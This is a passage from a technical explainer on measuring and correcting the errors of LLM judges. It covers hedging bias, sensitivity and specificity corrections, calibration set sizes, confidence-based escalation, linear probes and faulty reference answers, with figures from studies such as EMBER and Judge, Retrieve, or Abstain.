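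A judge that accepts every answer would pass every pair that changes only the wording, so the test also needs pairs that change a fact. People should also read the rewritten answers, because the effect of unnatural sentences can be mistaken for bias in the judge, as Datta and Baitalik found in their Hindi pilot.

For pairs that change only the wording, EMBER reports a verdict switch rate, the share of verdicts that change when a hedge or a phrase of certainty is added. This can reveal instability that accuracy does not show. When both outputs in a pairwise comparison contained hedges, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose slightly, from 77.0% to 78.9%. But 22.1% of its verdicts had changed, 10.1% from right to wrong and 12.0% from wrong to right, so the effects on accuracy mostly cancelled out.

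### How overall agreement hides a bias

Many papers report one figure for how often the judge agrees with people. EMBER's results for Llama-3-8B show how little readers can learn from that figure. Llama-3-8B judged 1,000 answers from new Bing, 847 of which people had marked correct. When the answers were plain, it accepted 92.4% of the correct ones and rejected 67.3% of the wrong ones, agreeing with people on 88.6% overall. When the same answers contained hedges, it accepted 66.6% of the correct ones and rejected 86.2% of the wrong ones, and overall agreement fell to 69.6%.

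If only one in ten test answers were hedged, overall agreement would be 86.7%. A developer who saw only this number would have no reason to suspect that the judge rejects a third of correct hedged answers.

Reporting agreement for each style helps, but agreement also depends on how many answers are right. If a weaker model got only 20% of questions right and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the judge would agree with people on 72% of plain answers and 82% of hedged ones. It would appear to handle hedged answers better only because it rejects them readily and most of the answers are wrong.

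Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Neither depends on what share of the answers are correct. Llama-3-8B's sensitivity falls from 0.924 for plain answers to 0.666 for hedged ones, while its specificity rises from 0.673 to 0.862.

### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

These two measures also make it possible to correct a model's score. If a model's true accuracy is a, the judge will on average accept this share of its answers:

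measured accuracy = a × sensitivity + (1 − a) × (1 − specificity)

The first term covers correct answers that the judge accepts and the second covers wrong answers that it lets through. Solving for a gives

a = (measured accuracy + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula comes from a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to automated judges. The formula only makes sense if sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, meaning the judge does better than chance.

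For new Bing's plain answers, Llama-3-8B's measured accuracy is

0.847 × 0.924 + 0.153 × 0.327 = 0.833

and for the hedged versions it is

0.847 × 0.666 + 0.153 × 0.138 = 0.585

The facts are the same and the true accuracy is 84.7% in both cases, but the hedges lower the measured score from about 83% to 59%. The table shows the corrected score for different error rates.

| Error rates used | Corrected accuracy, plain | Corrected accuracy, hedged |
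|---|---|---|
| Separate rates for each style | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| Rates from plain answers | 84.7% | 43.3% |
| Average of the two styles | 106.7% | 62.7% |

Only separate rates for each style recover the true score for both. With rates from plain answers, the corrected score for the hedged answers is further from the truth than the uncorrected one, because the formula uses a sensitivity that is too high for hedged answers and so attributes too many rejections to wrong answers. Average rates give an impossible score for the plain answers and a score 22 points too low for the hedged ones. They would give the right overall score for a test with equal numbers of each style, but a comparison between a model that hedges and one that doesn't would still be badly wrong.

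The first row is exact because the error rates come from the answers being scored. In practice, a developer estimates the rates on a calibration set, a separate set of answers that people have labelled, so the result has a margin of error.

Lee and colleagues assume that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the calibration and test sets. Unlike some other corrections, theirs allows the share of right answers to differ between the two sets. They acknowledge that an answer's length or style can break the assumption, and suggest estimating the rates separately for groups such as short and long answers. The figures for Llama-3-8B show how much this can matter for hedges.

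The same method works with more than two labels, but the developer must estimate more error rates. Three labels (correct, incorrect and not attempted) require six rates for each style, and adding a fourth label for evasive answers raises this to twelve. Rare labels may have too few examples for a stable estimate.

### How many human labels the correction needs

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 grading 1,000 test answers. With 200 calibration answers, the corrected 95% confidence interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. The usual interval around the uncorrected score almost never did, except at a few levels of accuracy where the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancelled out.

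But these intervals can be wide. Suppose people label 100 correct and 100 wrong hedged answers to estimate Llama-3-8B's error rates, and the test itself is very large. The corrected accuracy for new Bing would then have a margin of about ±15 percentage points, according to the paper's variance formula. The paper's rule for dividing labels between correct and wrong answers would assign about 137 to correct answers and 63 to wrong ones, which would reduce the margin to ±13 points.

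If the same people had instead labelled 200 randomly chosen answers from the test, without any judge, the margin of error would have been only 5 points. So correcting a weak judge's scores can give a less precise estimate than using human labels alone.

If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85 before its corrected score from a very large test can beat direct labelling with the same number of human labels. Just above that threshold, the judge is better only for models with an accuracy near 50%. If both are 0.98, it is better for any model with an accuracy between about 2% and 98%. Graders with a reference answer can reach that level on short factual questions.

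Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough to beat direct labelling, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another preference benchmark, AlpacaEval, so whether a judge is accurate enough also depends on the task.

Developers can also save effort by using one calibration set for several models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against doing this by default, because the judge's error rates may differ between models. It recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and whether the models share a calibration set. If two models are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead.

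### Simulated annotators and escalation

The correction fixes an average but doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong. If a judge can estimate how likely each of its verdicts is to be right, a developer can send the doubtful ones to a better judge or a person.

*Trust or Escalate* (2025) estimates a judge's confidence when it compares two answers. The judge compares the same pair five times, each time with a prompt that includes five example preferences from a different human annotator, to simulate five people. The method averages the probabilities the judge gives each answer and takes the higher average as the judge's confidence, which is low when the simulated annotators disagree.

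On AlpacaEval, this reduced GPT-4-turbo's expected calibration error (ECE) from about 0.22 to 0.095, and the smaller Mistral-7B's from 0.37 to 0.075. Imitating real people explains only part of the improvement. GPT-4-turbo's ECE still fell to 0.113 when its examples had random preferences, so most of its gain came from varying the prompt and averaging the results.

A cheap judge evaluates each pair first. If its confidence is below a threshold, the pair goes to a stronger judge. If the strongest judge's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict.

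To set a threshold, the developer starts with the strictest value and lowers it in steps. At each step, the developer counts how often the judge disagrees with people on a calibration set and calculates an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. The bound is higher than the observed rate because a small sample can contain few disagreements by luck. For example, 5 disagreements in 100 verdicts give a bound of about 10%, and 50 in 1,000 give about 6%. The developer keeps the last threshold reached before the bound exceeds the chosen limit.

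The researchers tested this on pairs of summaries, using three judges (Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo) and a target of 90% agreement with people. The system gave a verdict on 55.7% of the pairs and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4-turbo gave fewer than half of these verdicts. When GPT-4-turbo judged every pair alone, it never met the target. With a target of 95%, the system gave a verdict on only 28.9% of pairs.

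This guarantee covers agreement with the majority of human annotators about which answer is better, not factual accuracy. If annotators prefer confident wording or miss errors in it, as Hosking and colleagues found, a judge can meet the target by making the same mistakes. A judge of factual reliability would need a calibration set with checked facts instead of preferences.

### Linear probes

Asking a judge five times takes five times as much compute as asking once. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) estimate confidence from a single verdict with a linear probe, which multiplies each of the model's internal values by a fixed weight and adds up the results. They chose the weights to minimise the Brier score on thousands of pairwise verdicts that they knew to be right or wrong. They leave the judge itself unchanged but prompt it to express its uncertainty before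 the verdict, so the probe can also use signs of doubt in the judge's reasoning.

The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of one of their judges, Llama 70B, with three sources of confidence. The probe was trained on other examples from the first dataset but on none from the other two.

| Dataset | Confidence the judge states | Agreement among ten verdicts | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
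| JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |

The probe was the best calibrated on the first two datasets and needed about a tenth as much computation as collecting ten verdicts. On RewardBench, an easier set, it was the worst calibrated because it was too cautious. Radharapu and colleagues point out that a judge that always sounds sure will appear well calibrated when it is nearly always right. They suggest that caution is preferable where accepting a wrong verdict could do serious harm, as in medicine or law. However, a cautious judge also sends more verdicts to a person unnecessarily.

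A probe requires access to the judge's internal values, so developers can't use one with a judge they can reach only through a company's interface. They also have to fit the probe again for each judge. Its calibration could differ between plain and hedged answers, for the same reason that a judge's error rates do, so developers should measure it separately for each style.

### A judge that rules, searches or declines

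*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies a similar approach to factual answers in three steps, without giving the judge a reference.

1. The judge decides from memory whether the answer is true. If the probabilities it assigns to "True" and "False" are far enough apart, the verdict stands.
2. Otherwise, a program searches the web for the question and gives the judge the top three results. The judge decides again, and the verdict stands if it passes a second threshold.
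3. If the judge is still unsure, it declines.

The developer sets a limit on the share of the judge's verdicts that are allowed to be wrong. A program then tries pairs of thresholds on a calibration set and picks the pair that yields the most verdicts while keeping the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate within that limit.

The researchers tested four small judges on answers from two models to four sets of questions, with 1,000 answers for calibration and 1,000 for testing in each. On average, the error rate stayed at or below the limit in every combination. The table shows how many answers one judge, Qwen3-8B, ruled on with a 20% error limit when it graded its own answers. The last column uses a stricter calculation.

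| Questions | Memory only | Memory and search | Memory and search, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 93% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 30% |
| NQ-Open | 7% | 82% | 5% |

The strict column matters because the usual guarantee only covers a pair of thresholds chosen in advance. The program may try up to a million pairs, and the best-looking pair may look best partly by chance. The strict version accounts for this, but on NQ-Open it lets the judge rule on almost no answers. Badshah and colleagues argue that it is far too cautious, since neighbouring thresholds select nearly the same answers, and use the less strict version for their main results. Those results show that the method stayed within its limits in these tests, but don't prove that it always will.

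A limit of 20% is also loose for a factual judge, since one verdict in five could be wrong. At a 5% limit, no judge ruled on more than 21% of the answers in any combination in the main results. A better measure of confidence lets a judge rule on more answers. When the researchers fine-tuned an add-on to Qwen3-8B to predict the model's mistakes, the share of PopQA answers it could rule on at the 5% limit rose from zero to 71%.

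On HotpotQA, much of the judge's gain over memory alone may have come from the prompt for the second step, although the researchers credit most of the gain to the search results. When given that prompt with no search results in it, the judge ruled on 57% of answers at the 20% limit, compared with 5% from memory and 74% with real results.

The method also depends on labels from another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which judged each answer by comparing it with a reference. The limit therefore applies to disagreement with that model, not directly to factual errors. To limit factual errors directly, a developer would need labels from people.

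The guarantee assumes that new answers resemble the calibration set. When the researchers repeated the searches for two datasets about three months later, many of the pages had changed, but the error rate stayed within the limit. Changing the judge, task or answering model requires a new calibration. This seriously restricts the method's use in reinforcement learning, where the answering model changes throughout training.

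A judge can also be biased and still meet a limit on its overall error rate. If a tenth of the answers it rules on are hedged, it could be wrong on 46% of those and 6% of the rest and still have an error rate of 10%. It might also decline hedged answers more often than plain ones, so that a score based only on its verdicts would mostly leave hedged answers out. Developers should report both the error rate and the share of declined answers for each style. Someone also has to grade the declined answers, or the score will cover mainly the easy cases.

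Agreement among a panel of judges is a better measure of confidence when the judges' mistakes are independent. If three judges each miss 20% of false claims and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss a given false claim only 0.8% of the time. If they miss the same claims because they have the same gaps in their knowledge, all three will miss it 20% of the time. *JuryProbe* (2026) tests for such shared mistakes with deliberately corrupted facts. When the risk is high, it sends claims that the panel has accepted to a judge that checks them against evidence.

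### Errors in the reference answers

A judge can agree perfectly with human annotators and still be wrong if both mark answers by comparing them with the same faulty reference answers. At least some of the human labels should therefore come from people who check original sources without seeing the reference answer.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas and colleagues dealt with incorrect reference answers, dropped most of the questions in Wei and colleagues' SimpleQA, changed some of the rest and improved the judge's prompt. A difference between a model's scores on the two versions could therefore come from the corrected reference answers, the choice of questions or the new grading rules. To separate these causes, a developer would have to grade the same model answers with both prompts and both sets of references.

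Cheng and colleagues tried to avoid such errors when they wrote new questions for FACTS Parametric. Wikipedia has to support every reference answer, and each question either asks about a fact that doesn't change or specifies a date, as in "Who was the US president in 1995?" This prevents reference answers from going out of date, but an error in Wikipedia could still make one wrong.

To find faults in an existing benchmark, a developer can start with questions where several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the reference. This can be efficient, as Li and colleagues found when they rechecked disputed labels. But models can share a mistake, so their agreement is only a reason to check. This method also misses wrong references that the models repeat, so the developer should check a random sample as well.

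Good sources disagree on some questions, such as the one about Leonard's studio, so there is no clear correction to make. A developer could look for a document from the time, such as a lease, or accept both years. If neither option is satisfactory, dropping the question is better than penalising a model for giving an answer found in a respectable source.
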